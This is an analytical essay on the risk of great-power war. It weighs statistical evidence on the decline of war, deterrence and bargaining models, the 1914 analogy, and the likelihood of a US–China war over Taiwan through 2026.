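The apparent decline in war depends even more on dividing deaths by population. The world had about 1.3 billion people in 1850 and 6.1 billion in 2000, so a war with a million battle deaths counts as 79 per 100,000 people in 1850 but only 16 in 2000. Even if wars had killed the same numbers of soldiers throughout, this measure would show a steep decline. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) estimates that the average probability of a decline never rises above 37% using raw deaths. Using deaths per head, the probability rises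 above 66% and is highest for a break in 1947.

Both measures are legitimate. Deaths per head show the danger to an average person. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006) found in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* that this danger fell significantly after the Second World War and again later. But population growth can lower it without making any government less willing to fight, and the chance of a great-power war depends on what governments will do.

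### Why the tests disagree

Clauset and the Oslo statisticians studied the same 95 wars. Clauset found that chance could explain the relative peace since 1945, while the Oslo group found that the best-fitting model included a change. Both results can be right, because a real but moderate decline in war may fit the data best and still be too small to rule out chance.

Pooling data from a long period can also hide a recent change. Spagat and van Weezel gave the example of a coin that lands heads half the time for 500 flips and 30% of the time for the next 65. Testing all 565 flips together would probably miss the change, but comparing the last 65 with the first 500 would reveal it. They made this point against Cirillo and Taleb, whose dataset of 565 conflicts spans 2,000 years.

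The result also depends on which wars are counted. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that includes many of the wars outside Europe missing from the Correlates of War data. New wars began at 1.34 a year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be below 1 in 10,000. For the larger half of the wars, those with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the corresponding probability is about 3 in 100.

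They found no good evidence that the largest quarter of wars had become less frequent. Their test may have missed a decline, since they calculated that it would fail to detect a 30% fall in the rate of larger-than-median wars more than half the time. But the list includes ten wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed from 1800 to 1950 and four from 1951 to 2011, or about one every 15 years in both periods. The strongest evidence of decline therefore concerns small and medium wars, many of them colonial wars of the nineteenth century.

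Better medicine complicates all the comparisons. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that armies now save many soldiers who would once have died, so battle deaths have fallen faster than fighting has. Spagat and his co-authors replied that saving lives is part of the decline. That is a fair answer about how many people war kills, but not about how readily states go to war.

None of these tests covers the great powers alone. The most direct evidence for the durable-peace view is still that they have not fought each other since 1953, which would be very unlikely if wars between them came at the rate seen since 1816. Whether this peace will continue depends on what has caused it.

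### Nuclear deterrence

Before 1945, leaders who started wars often expected to win quickly, and could hope that their country would survive a defeat. Waltz argued that a leader who attacks a nuclear power can count on neither. Jervis stressed that this depends on each side having a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to destroy the attacker even after a surprise attack. Neither side can then win by striking first. The United States and Russia have met this condition for decades, and China's nuclear build-up is making its own retaliation more certain. This condition will last unless some new technology, perhaps AI, allows one side to find and destroy the other's weapons.

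In 1983 Waltz and Robert Art called the chance of war between America and Russia "practically nil" because of the fear of escalation. Mueller quoted them in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* and disagreed. He thought the superpowers would have avoided war even without nuclear weapons. Both remembered the Second World War and were broadly content with their gains from it. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over invasion. Stalin also knew what American industry could do, since the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and 1,966 locomotives during the war. Even if he had conquered Western Europe, he couldn't have stopped the Americans from arming for a long war and coming back.

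Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite American industrial power, so fear of a long war is not a reliable deterrent. Mueller's other reasons have also weakened with time. Trump, Putin and Xi were all born after the Second World War, so none of them remembers it. Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine and China claims Taiwan, so neither is content with its present borders. On Mueller's account, the present is therefore more dangerous than the Cold War was, but on Waltz's account the main cause of the peace, nuclear weapons, is still in place.

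The close calls of the Cold War are the best reason to doubt that deterrence is safe. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

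Defenders of deterrence can point out that in every case someone hesitated, as people tend to do when a mistake would be catastrophic. But the fact that no nuclear war happened is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 42 years from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union, the world would still have had a 66% chance of avoiding it.

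Deterrence may also make smaller wars easier to start. In the 1960s the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that if both sides are sure neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer using force at a lower level. Scholars now call this the stability–instability paradox. The standard example is the Kargil war of 1999. Less than a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and seized mountain posts on the Indian side. India fought for more than two months to push them out but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line, and Pakistan withdrew under American pressure. The two nuclear-armed states limited the fighting, but it still killed more than 1,000 soldiers. That restraint may be fading, since India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan when the two countries fought for four days in May 2025.

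The war in Ukraine fits the same pattern. Russia's nuclear arsenal has helped keep NATO's troops out, and NATO's has probably discouraged Russia from attacking the supply routes through Poland. Neither arsenal stopped Russia from invading Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

### Trade

Bruce Russett and John Oneal tested several causes of peace together and found that trade was associated with a 32% lower risk of fatal disputes between states. Part of this association may exist because countries that expect to stay on good terms are more willing to trade. A 32% reduction is also modest compared with the fall in great-power wars that trade would have to explain. Trade can't explain the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, because they traded very little.

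The classic objection to the claim that trade prevents war is the outbreak of war in 1914. By Gat's figures, exports and imports together equaled about half of GDP in Britain and France in the early twentieth century, and more than a third in Germany. Gat replied that the great powers were already returning to protectionism and feared that rival empires would divide the world economy between them. But the empires didn't fully close to outside trade until the 1930s, so in 1914 the fear of losing trade would have had to outweigh the large amount of trade that still existed. Russia also invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was the main customer for its gas.

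Trade between the United States and China is still very large, but it does less to keep the peace than it once did. China supplied about 22% of American goods imports in 2017 and about 13% in 2024, though some Chinese products now arrive through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. In 2025 each government used trade to put pressure on the other. The United States briefly raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100%, and China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. The two governments reached a truce in October, which suggests that each still fears losing the other as a supplier or customer.

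### Democracy

Established democracies have almost never fought wars against each other. Gat argued that their citizens are used to settling disputes by law and come to expect the same abroad. Democracy has probably helped end the old rivalries among Britain, France, Germany and Japan, so fewer pairs of powerful states are now likely to fight.

The peace among democracies does not explain the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. It also gives little reason to expect peace now, because no two of the United States, Russia and China are both democracies. Gat himself called the return of authoritarian great powers with capitalist economies perhaps the most significant challenge to the peace. He wrote that these powers share in whatever peace comes from trade, but not in the peace among liberal democracies.

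### Institutions and the norm against conquest

Governments once treated conquest as a lawful way to gain territory. They renounced war as a tool of policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, and the UN Charter of 1945 banned the use of force against another state's territory. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro estimated that an average state could expect to suffer a conquest about once in a human lifetime before 1928, but only once or twice in a thousand years since 1948. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a UN-approved coalition reversed the annexation within seven months.

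The Security Council can't do this to a great power, because each permanent member has a veto. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. The UN General Assembly condemned the second annexation by 143 votes to 5, so most governments still upheld the norm against conquest, but Russia has kept most of the land it took. American support for the norm has also become less dependable. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a resolution that condemned the invasion. A month earlier, Trump had declined to rule out using force to gain Greenland, a territory of Denmark, a NATO ally. Gat wrote in 2019 that Canada did not fear conquest by the United States. In 2025 Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become an American state, though he spoke of economic pressure, not invasion.

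The norm may also protect whole countries better than small pieces of them. In *The Stupidity of War*, Mueller suggested that states confident of avoiding war may feel freer to do things that once provoked it, such as "seizing bits of territory". Two great powers could end up at war over such a seizure even if both strongly wanted to avoid one.

### The return of wars between states

In July 2021, *War is on the Rocks* (Mueller, 2021) counted only four wars between states in the previous 30 years. Russia invaded Ukraine less than eight months later. The number of armed conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, the most in any year since 1946, according to Uppsala University's conflict database (*UCDP*, 2026). The war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of the world's battle deaths.

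The record is less alarming than it sounds, because the database includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, and the world has far more states than in 1946. Several of the eight were short clashes, such as those between Thailand and Cambodia. But Rustad (2026) found in *Conflict trends* that several dormant border disputes had turned violent, as would happen if the norm against using force were weaker. The American war with Iran began too late to appear in these figures.

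None of the eight conflicts put great powers on opposite sides. Russia has fought Ukraine and the United States has fought Iran, but neither has fought the other or China. A general revulsion against war should have restrained them from fighting Ukraine and Iran too, whereas nuclear deterrence would restrain great powers only from fighting each other. The pattern therefore supports Waltz and Jervis more than Mueller. It also means that peace between the great powers depends more on deterrence in 2026 than it did in 2005, when trade between the United States and China was growing fast, Russia worked with NATO in a joint council, and treaties still limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

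## The case that the coming years are unusually dangerous

Nuclear deterrence works only while leaders expect a great-power war to leave them worse off than peace. People who think the coming years are unusually dangerous see several ways that expectation could fail. China may be overtaking the United States, or it may be near its peak and afraid of decline. The world may have come to resemble Europe in 1914. The wars in Ukraine and Iran may merge. Each claim needs an explanation of why governments that know how much harm war does would still choose it.

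### Why rational governments would fight at all

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. The central puzzle about war, according to Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is why governments fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. The lack of a world government doesn't solve the puzzle, and neither does the fact that leaders sometimes expect to gain more from a war than they lose, because a peaceful division would still be better for both sides.

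Fearon thought rational leaders could miss such a deal for two main reasons. The first is that governments keep secrets about their military strength and willingness to fight, and have an incentive to exaggerate both, so a rival can't learn the truth by asking and may offer too little. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good deal but one would have reason to break it later. Fearon was less convinced that some prizes are impossible to divide, since governments can usually trade concessions on other issues.

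Commitment problems explain preventive war. A declining state may have little reason to expect an attack, but it can expect worse terms as its rival grows. The rising state would gladly promise to behave well to avoid a war while it is still weak, but no court or police force could hold it to that promise once it was strong.

Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that secrets can't fully explain war. After a few years of fighting, each side knows the other well, yet some wars go on. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Powell therefore assumed that both sides know everything about each other, and asked when they would still fight.

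### A worked example

Suppose a declining state and a rising state must divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight now, the declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. If they wait, the declining state's chance falls to 0.3. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state. To avoid war, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state is the stronger side and needs to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, so it attacks.

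The rising state would like to promise more, but it can't credibly promise to accept less than 0.6 in the second period, because it could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting then. Its most generous credible offer is therefore 1 now and 0.4 later, a total of 1.4, which is less than 1.5.

Changing one number at a time shows what drives the result.

| Declining state's chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Most that peace offers | Result |
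|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | At least 1 | Peace |

In the second row, the balance of power shifts slowly, so the declining state loses little by waiting. In the last row, the shift is as fast as in the first, but the losses from war would be too great to make fighting worthwhile. Fast shifts in power make war more likely, but large enough expected losses can outweigh that effect.

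In Powell's own version, the two states can bargain indefinitely. War destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the rising state's chance of winning increases once, by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state attacks whenever Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. At 25%, the shift must exceed 33 points, and at 50% it would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A full nuclear exchange would destroy far more than half of anything two great powers could be fighting over, so in this model no shift in power could justify one.

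But the calculation depends on how much leaders expect a war to destroy. A leader might think that a war would destroy 5% of the prize if it stayed conventional and all of it if it turned nuclear, and put the chance of it turning nuclear at 5%. That leader would expect to lose about 10% of the prize, so a shift of 11 points is again enough. Deterrence can therefore fail even if no one wants a nuclear war, if leaders are confident enough that they can keep a war limited.

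Powell showed that the same condition covers other routes to war. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f* and being attacked lowers it by *f*, agreements break down when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*, because a state that waits gives its rival the advantage. Conceding a place of military value, such as the Golan Heights, can have a similar effect because it makes the next demand harder to refuse. Powell also argued that, apart from this condition, a government may prefer one war to the expense of deterring a rival forever.

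The early Cold War is the hardest test for these ideas. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew the Soviet Union would get them too. A larger and more predictable shift in power is hard to imagine. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but Truman and later Eisenhower rejected the idea, partly because the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe and partly for moral reasons, which the model leaves out.

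### Overtaking powers

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leading state. Many scholars at the time believed instead that an even balance of power keeps the peace. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest states since the late nineteenth century had fought major wars with each other only when one was overtaking the other, and then in about half of the cases. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) offered an explanation. Economies grow at different rates, but borders, rules and privileges tend to stay as the winners of the last big war left them. As the mismatch grows, the rising state has more reason to overturn the arrangement, and the leading state has more reason to fight while it is still ahead.

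In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison of Harvard University popularized the idea that war becomes more likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He called it Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison listed 16 such cases since the late fifteenth century, 12 of which ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain, Britain and the United States, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Britain and France with reunified Germany.

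Critics such as the political scientist Steve Chan have objected to how Allison chose his cases. The list has no clear rule for what counts as a ruling power. It includes Japan's rise against China and Russia, which was a regional contest, but leaves out China's peaceful rise past Japan. If historians are more likely to notice rivalries that ended in war, the share of wars on the list will be too high. Some of the wars also fit the theory badly. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, Japan's economy was about a fifth the size of America's and in no position to overtake it. The original example is doubtful too. The historian Donald Kagan argued that Athenian power had stopped growing in the years before the war with Sparta.

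Historians also disagree about Britain and Germany. Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), treated their conflict as an example of a general rule that rising and declining powers clash. Mount (2026), in *Out of the Duchies*, reviewed a new history of the two countries by Jan Rüger, who rejects any such rule. Rüger thinks the war of 1914 was "neither accidental nor inevitable" and came from decisions that leaders could have made differently.

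Allison's figure of 12 wars in 16 rivalries also doesn't imply a 75% chance of war soon, because the rivalries lasted for generations. If they lasted 50 years on average, his count works out at about a 2.7% chance of war a year, or 24% a decade, which is not far above the rate of two general wars a century. All 12 wars started before 1946. The two rivalries that he dates entirely after the Second World War are the only ones with nuclear weapons, and both stayed peaceful, though two cases prove little.

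It isn't clear whether China is overtaking the United States, because the answer depends on how their economies are measured. The Yale historian Odd Arne Westad puts China at about 19% of the world economy and the United States at about 15% in *Trump, Xi, and the Specter of 1914* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Those shares adjust for lower prices in China, and by that measure China overtook the United States years ago without a war. At market exchange rates, which matter more for buying foreign goods, China's economy fell from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2024.

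### Powers that expect to decline

In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands of Johns Hopkins University and Michael Beckley of Tufts University argued that a rising power is most aggressive when its growth slows and its rivals begin to surround it. By then it is strong enough to challenge the existing order, and it fears that it will never have a better chance. Their main examples were Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941, and they expected the threat from China to be greatest in the 2020s.

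There is good evidence for the slowdown. China's economy last grew by more than 10% in 2010, and by 2019 growth had fallen to about 6%. The official figure for 2024 was 5%, but Westad cites estimates of between 2% and 3%. Local governments and property companies have large debts, and many young people can't find work. The population is shrinking too. Westad expects China to lose at least 200 million people by 2050, when more than 40% of its population will be over 60, compared with 30% in the United States.

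Westad also gives some evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, which matters more to the argument than the figures. He reports talk in Beijing that China's relative economic influence is now at its peak, though he adds that not all decision-makers think so. In a Stimson Center interview (*Arne Westad*, 2026), he said that many people in Beijing expect India to grow much stronger over the next generation, just as Germans before 1914 expected Russia to. American tariffs and export controls may strengthen the feeling of encirclement. Westad compares them with the economic containment that Germany believed it faced before the First World War, and Japan before the Second.

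The best reply is that China's economy can slow without its military prospects getting worse. China makes 28% to 31% of the world's manufactured goods, depending on the estimate. Its official military budget has been growing by about 7% a year, and its nuclear arsenal is growing faster. A Chinese leader who expects the military balance to improve has a reason to wait. Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors argued in 2022 that China had not reached the peak of its power and that its leaders knew it. The demographic decline is also slow. A loss of 200 million people by 2050 is about 0.6% of the population a year, and in Powell's model slow shifts in power don't cause war.

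The historical examples are weaker than they look. Germany's economy had not peaked in 1914, and its leaders were worried about the Russian army. Japan was short of oil in 1941 because the United States had cut off its supply, which is different from a slowdown at home. The Soviet economy stagnated from the 1970s. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but the Soviet Union never attacked the West and gave up its empire in Eastern Europe almost without a fight. M. Taylor Fravel, who studies China's territorial disputes, has found that Chinese leaders often compromised with neighbours when they faced serious trouble at home.

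Combining this argument with Allison's also creates a problem. Fast growth would mean China is overtaking the United States and slow growth would mean it is peaking, so anyone who accepts both arguments can find danger in any growth figure. Growth figures therefore can't show whether the danger is real. A sign that China's leaders expect their chances in a war to get much worse within a few years would be evidence, but talk of an economic peak doesn't establish that they expect this.

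### The comparison with 1914

Westad's *The Coming Storm* (2026) compares the present to the years before the First World War. He told the Stimson Center that he wrote it out of irritation with comparisons to the Cold War. The world now has several great powers instead of two, they share an economic system, and ideology explains less of what they do. Globalisation is retreating and nationalism is growing, as they were before 1914. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, he was less worried by comparisons with 1939, because the hatreds of the 1930s came from a catastrophic war and a global depression.

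In Westad's version, the United States is Britain, a leading power that feels its position slipping, and China is imperial Germany. Russia is Austria-Hungary, a declining power that could drag its stronger partner into a war, and India is France. Some of the economic data fit the comparison quite well. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23% in 1890 to 13.5% in 1913, according to the Claremont Review of Books' *The Lamps Are Going Out*. But Britain still had 45 battleships to Germany's 26 when war came, so it had declined much less than it feared.

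It is debatable which of today's countries correspond to those of 1914. *Lions of today, sheep of tomorrow* (Milanovic, 2026) notes that Ukraine would be a good match for Serbia, which would make Europe the counterpart of France and the most likely place for a war to start. Westad considers East Asia the most likely place because he thinks it is the most important region. Peter Slezkine, interviewing Westad for the Stimson Center, asked why China shouldn't be compared to the United States of 1900, a rising power that overtook Britain peacefully. Westad answered that an ocean separated the United States from the trouble, while most of today's flashpoints are close to China's borders. The Lowy Institute's review, *In the mirror of the future*, says Westad's book offers parallels but doesn't attempt a rigorous comparison.

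Westad's evidence on public opinion is weaker than he suggests. In the introduction to Macmillan's *Warnings from History*, he reports that two in five Americans think a war with China is likely within five years, and that such suspicion is much greater than before the First World War. Nobody conducted national opinion polls before 1914, so there is no way to check the comparison.

Leaders' beliefs are the more important part of the comparison. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, Westad described how some leaders decided that if war had to come, "it would be better that it happened now rather than later". The worked example shows why this belief is so dangerous. A leader who is certain that war will come in the second period compares a 0.8 chance of winning now with a 0.3 chance later. The leader expects to suffer the losses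 of war either way, so the prospect of heavy losses no longer deters an attack as it normally would.

Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote in Good Authority's *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (2014) that every major power in continental Europe concluded that 1914 was a good year to fight. Germany saw its ally Austria losing influence in the Balkans and expected Russia's military power to grow by 40% within three years. Russia and France were both ready for war and committed to each other, and each feared facing Germany alone in a later crisis.

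They can't all have been right, since a year that favours one side is bad for its enemy. Snyder's explanation was that all their armies planned to attack at once because they mistakenly believed attack was the best defence. Van Evera (1984) found that Europeans also expected short, decisive wars, and that the German chancellor spoke of "a brief storm". In terms of Powell's model, they underestimated the cost of war and overestimated the advantage of striking first. Railways made this worse by letting armies mobilise so fast that mobilising became almost an act of war.

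*Better Now Than Later* (Snyder, 2014) treats the paradox as a sign of the limits of bargaining theory, which has trouble explaining leaders who are all optimistic at once. Jack Levy challenged this account in an exchange with Snyder, *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy, 2015). Russia fits Snyder's account least well, because its rearmament programme was due to run until 1917, which gave it a reason to delay.

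The obvious difference from 1914 is nuclear weapons. Westad argues that people before 1914 also expected new weapons, such as battleships, long-range artillery and aircraft, to prevent war. He fears that nuclear deterrence is less reliable among many nuclear powers than it was between two. He may be right that it has become more complicated. But leaders could hope to win quickly with the earlier weapons, while in a nuclear war they can hope for that only if they are confident that the war will stay limited.

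Westad thinks leaders could again come to believe that they can use force without starting a larger great-power war. He told the Stimson Center that China would be strongly tempted to use force if it believed this, and that European leaders made the same bet before 1914. He also believes that a clear British promise to support France and Russia might have stopped Germany. Milanovic pointed out that Britain had at most 48 hours to make that promise. Domino Theory's *Are the U.S. and China Living in 1914?* recounts from Westad's book that the Kaiser himself tried to calm the crisis in late July, but his officials made sure that Vienna heard too late.

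Other differences are more reassuring. Snyder noted that the sea separates most of the rivals in East Asia, which favours the defender. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can the US and China Avoid the Mistakes of 1914?*, Westad accepted that international institutions and America's alliances give leaders ways to prevent war that nobody had in 1914, if they choose to use them. Today's leaders also know that the 1914 crisis led to a world war.

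### Separate wars that join up

The Second World War began as several wars. Japan invaded China in 1937 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939, and for two years the two conflicts stayed largely separate. Germany's defeat of France and the Netherlands in 1940 left their Asian colonies almost undefended, which gave Japan an opening. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later. Brands warned in January 2024 that the conflicts in Ukraine, the Middle East and East Asia could merge in a similar way. Later that year the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow compared China, Russia, Iran and North Korea with the Axis of the 1930s, and wrote that the greatest danger might come within one to three years.

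Some of the links have since strengthened. *World War III Alarm Bells Ring on Trump's Watch* (Palmer, 2026) cited a New York Times report that Russia is suspected of giving Iran better drone technology and satellite intelligence, which Iran allegedly used to attack American warships and troops. China has allegedly supported Russia's war with money and military aid. The political scientist Paul Poast told the Times that Russia and the United States "do everything but pull the triggers in each other's war". *Experts warn of worldwide war amid increasingly intertwined conflicts* (Rao, 2026) cited August reports that Russia was shipping military supplies to Iran.

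Wars can also affect each other without any cooperation. American ships enforcing the blockade of Iran can't also be in the western Pacific, and missiles fired over the Gulf can't be sent to Taiwan or Ukraine. While the war lasts, China and Russia would each have a better chance in a fight with the United States than they will after it ends, which puts them in the position of the declining state in the worked example. The advantage is probably small for now, and neither has used it to attack American forces.

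Slezkine gave Westad the best reply to the argument about wars merging, which is that the wars of the past five years have mostly stayed where they started. Russia and China have not fought for Iran, and the war in Ukraine has barely crossed the country's borders, though many governments are involved. Westad agreed, but said people had thought the same about the Boer War and the Balkan Wars. He thinks those wars helped persuade the great powers that they had to act or be left behind.

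Formal alliances strongly affect whether a war spreads. In 1914 a network of promises turned an attack on Serbia into a continental war within about a week. Russia's 2025 treaty with Iran contains no promise of mutual defence, and Russia stayed out when the United States attacked Iran. Its 2024 treaty with North Korea does, and North Korean soldiers have fought against Ukraine. NATO's promise is the strongest, so a war that spread into Poland or Estonia would be much harder to contain than one that spread around the Gulf.

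Brands himself told the Times that he expects the nuclear threat to keep the great powers from "full-on confrontation". He foresees persistent violence and linked crises, which he said could still escalate into a world war. Rao likewise cited an expert who thought that a new world war might be less violent than the last two. A "world war" in the sense of connected regional and proxy wars may already be close, but it would not be a great-power war.

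### Dates and odds

These theories describe conditions that last for years or decades, so they can't predict when a war will start. A war also needs a trigger, which is usually unpredictable. Westad noted in Foreign Affairs that Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary, later recalled that the world had looked calmer at the start of 1914 than it had before. Westad believes that without the assassination in Sarajevo, something else would probably have started the war within a reasonable time. If so, a good analyst in 1912 could have said that the risk was high, but not that war would come in 1914.

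The people who make these arguments often give a time frame. Westad wrote in 2024 that China and the United States seemed to be sleepwalking towards a confrontation over Taiwan "at some point within the next decade", as quoted in China-US Focus' *Time to wake up!* (2024). He now calls his book "a warning, not a prophecy". Zelikow's three-year period ends in 2027, and Brands and Beckley's decade ends in 2029. The year 2027 comes up most often because American officials say Xi has told his army to be able to take Taiwan by then, but that is a deadline for readiness, not a decision to invade.

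The peace since these warnings is weak evidence against them. Someone who thought in 2022 that the risk of a great-power war had doubled from 2% to 4% a year should still have put the chance of peace until the end of 2026 at 85%. Likewise, a war would not have proved the theories right.

It makes more sense to treat the structural arguments as reasons to multiply whatever long-run rate of great-power war seems right. If the normal risk is 2% a year and the present is three times as dangerous, the chance of war over ten years rises from 18% to 46%. If lasting changes since 1945 have cut the normal risk to 0.4%, the same multiplier raises the ten-year chance from 4% to 11%. No study has measured the multiplier, and three is only an illustration. The number of active conflicts involving a great power, the open dispute over Taiwan and the loss of arms control seem to justify a moderate increase.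 A much larger increase would require evidence that some government expects its position to collapse soon, or believes it can fight another great power without heavy losses. A rival's sudden lead in AI could make a government expect such a collapse sooner than a rival's economic growth ever has.

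## Would a Taiwan crisis become a war between the United States and China?

Taiwan is the trigger that experts discuss most. It is a democracy of 23 million people, and China has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no formal diplomatic ties with Taiwan, but it is the island's main arms supplier and might fight to defend it. A crisis there would become a great-power war only if China used force serious enough to draw in the United States, an American president ordered American forces to fight, and the fighting grew beyond a limited clash. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore be fairly likely even if a war between the two countries is much less likely.

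### The 2027 date

In late 2020 China's leaders added a 2027 target to their plans for modernising the military, according to Beyond the Horizon, a think tank. That year is the centenary of the People's Liberation Army, and the target came before older goals for 2035 and 2049. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. Military planners have since called the period up to 2027 the "Davidson window". In February 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said Xi Jinping had told his army to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully. China has never publicly confirmed such an order.

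Many people took Burns to mean that China planned to invade in 2027, though he had spoken only of readiness. The US Army also uses 2027 as a deadline. General Ronald Clark, who commands the army's forces in the Pacific and helped prepare Davidson's testimony, said in October 2026 that his command was still working towards it. He called it a target for preparedness and said he was not forecasting an invasion, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

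Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, thinks 2027 has had too much attention. He said at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that he had been as worried about every year since Davidson's testimony as about 2027 (transcript, *Report Launch*, CSIS, 2025).

### Whether Beijing will use force

American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. They wrote that Chinese officials know an invasion from the sea would "carry a high risk of failure" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Intelligence*). Three months earlier, the Pentagon had told Congress that China expected to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Pentagon also said that China had practised several parts of such a war in 2024, including strikes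 on American forces in the Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2025). The two assessments are compatible because the agencies were describing China's intentions and the Pentagon its capabilities.

Some China experts told The Washington Times (2026) that the agencies' judgement was faulty. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), in The National Interest, argued that the agencies had understated China's strategy for Taiwan. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) pointed out that the public version of the assessment gave little reasoning and came out as Trump was taking a softer tone towards China.

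But in the autumn, officials speaking anonymously to Reuters went further and said an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Their two main reasons were that China's military was behind schedule and that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 presidential election.

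Forecasts of an invasion in the next few months are more reliable than forecasts for 2030, because China would first have to assemble hundreds of ships and a large army on its coast. American satellites would probably detect this buildup, as they detected Russian troops gathering around Ukraine in late 2021. But a blockade by coast guard ships already at sea could start with much less warning.

Xi's campaign against corruption has removed much of China's high command. The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, has gone from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. One of the officials who spoke to Reuters said that China's exercises were smaller and less threatening in 2025 than in earlier years, and recovered somewhat in 2026. The official also said that Chinese commanders seemed dissatisfied with the military's readiness.

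Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, gave a more worrying account on 5 December 2026. He said that China's training in 2026 was the largest ever, breaking the record set in 2025. According to *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026), he also said that China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighter aircraft and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months. Paparo and the anonymous official may have been counting different things, since a military can train more overall while holding less threatening drills around Taiwan.

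*Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes disruption and progress in China's military at the same time. New ships and missiles don't replace experienced commanders, who would have to coordinate a landing that none of them has attempted. The purges therefore probably make an invasion less likely in the next year or two. Over a longer period, they could make one more likely if the purged generals' replacements are afraid to tell Xi that an attack would fail.

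Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) stresses the island's separate identity, while the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) favours closer ties with China. If Chinese officials hope that the KMT will win in 2028, they have a reason to wait. That hope is weaker now that the DPP has won 10 of the 22 top posts in the local elections of 28 November 2026, up from five in 2022. The result makes a DPP victory in 2028 more likely, according to *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026). President Lai Ching-te of the DPP, whom Beijing calls a diehard supporter of independence, has an approval rating above 50% and will almost certainly run again.

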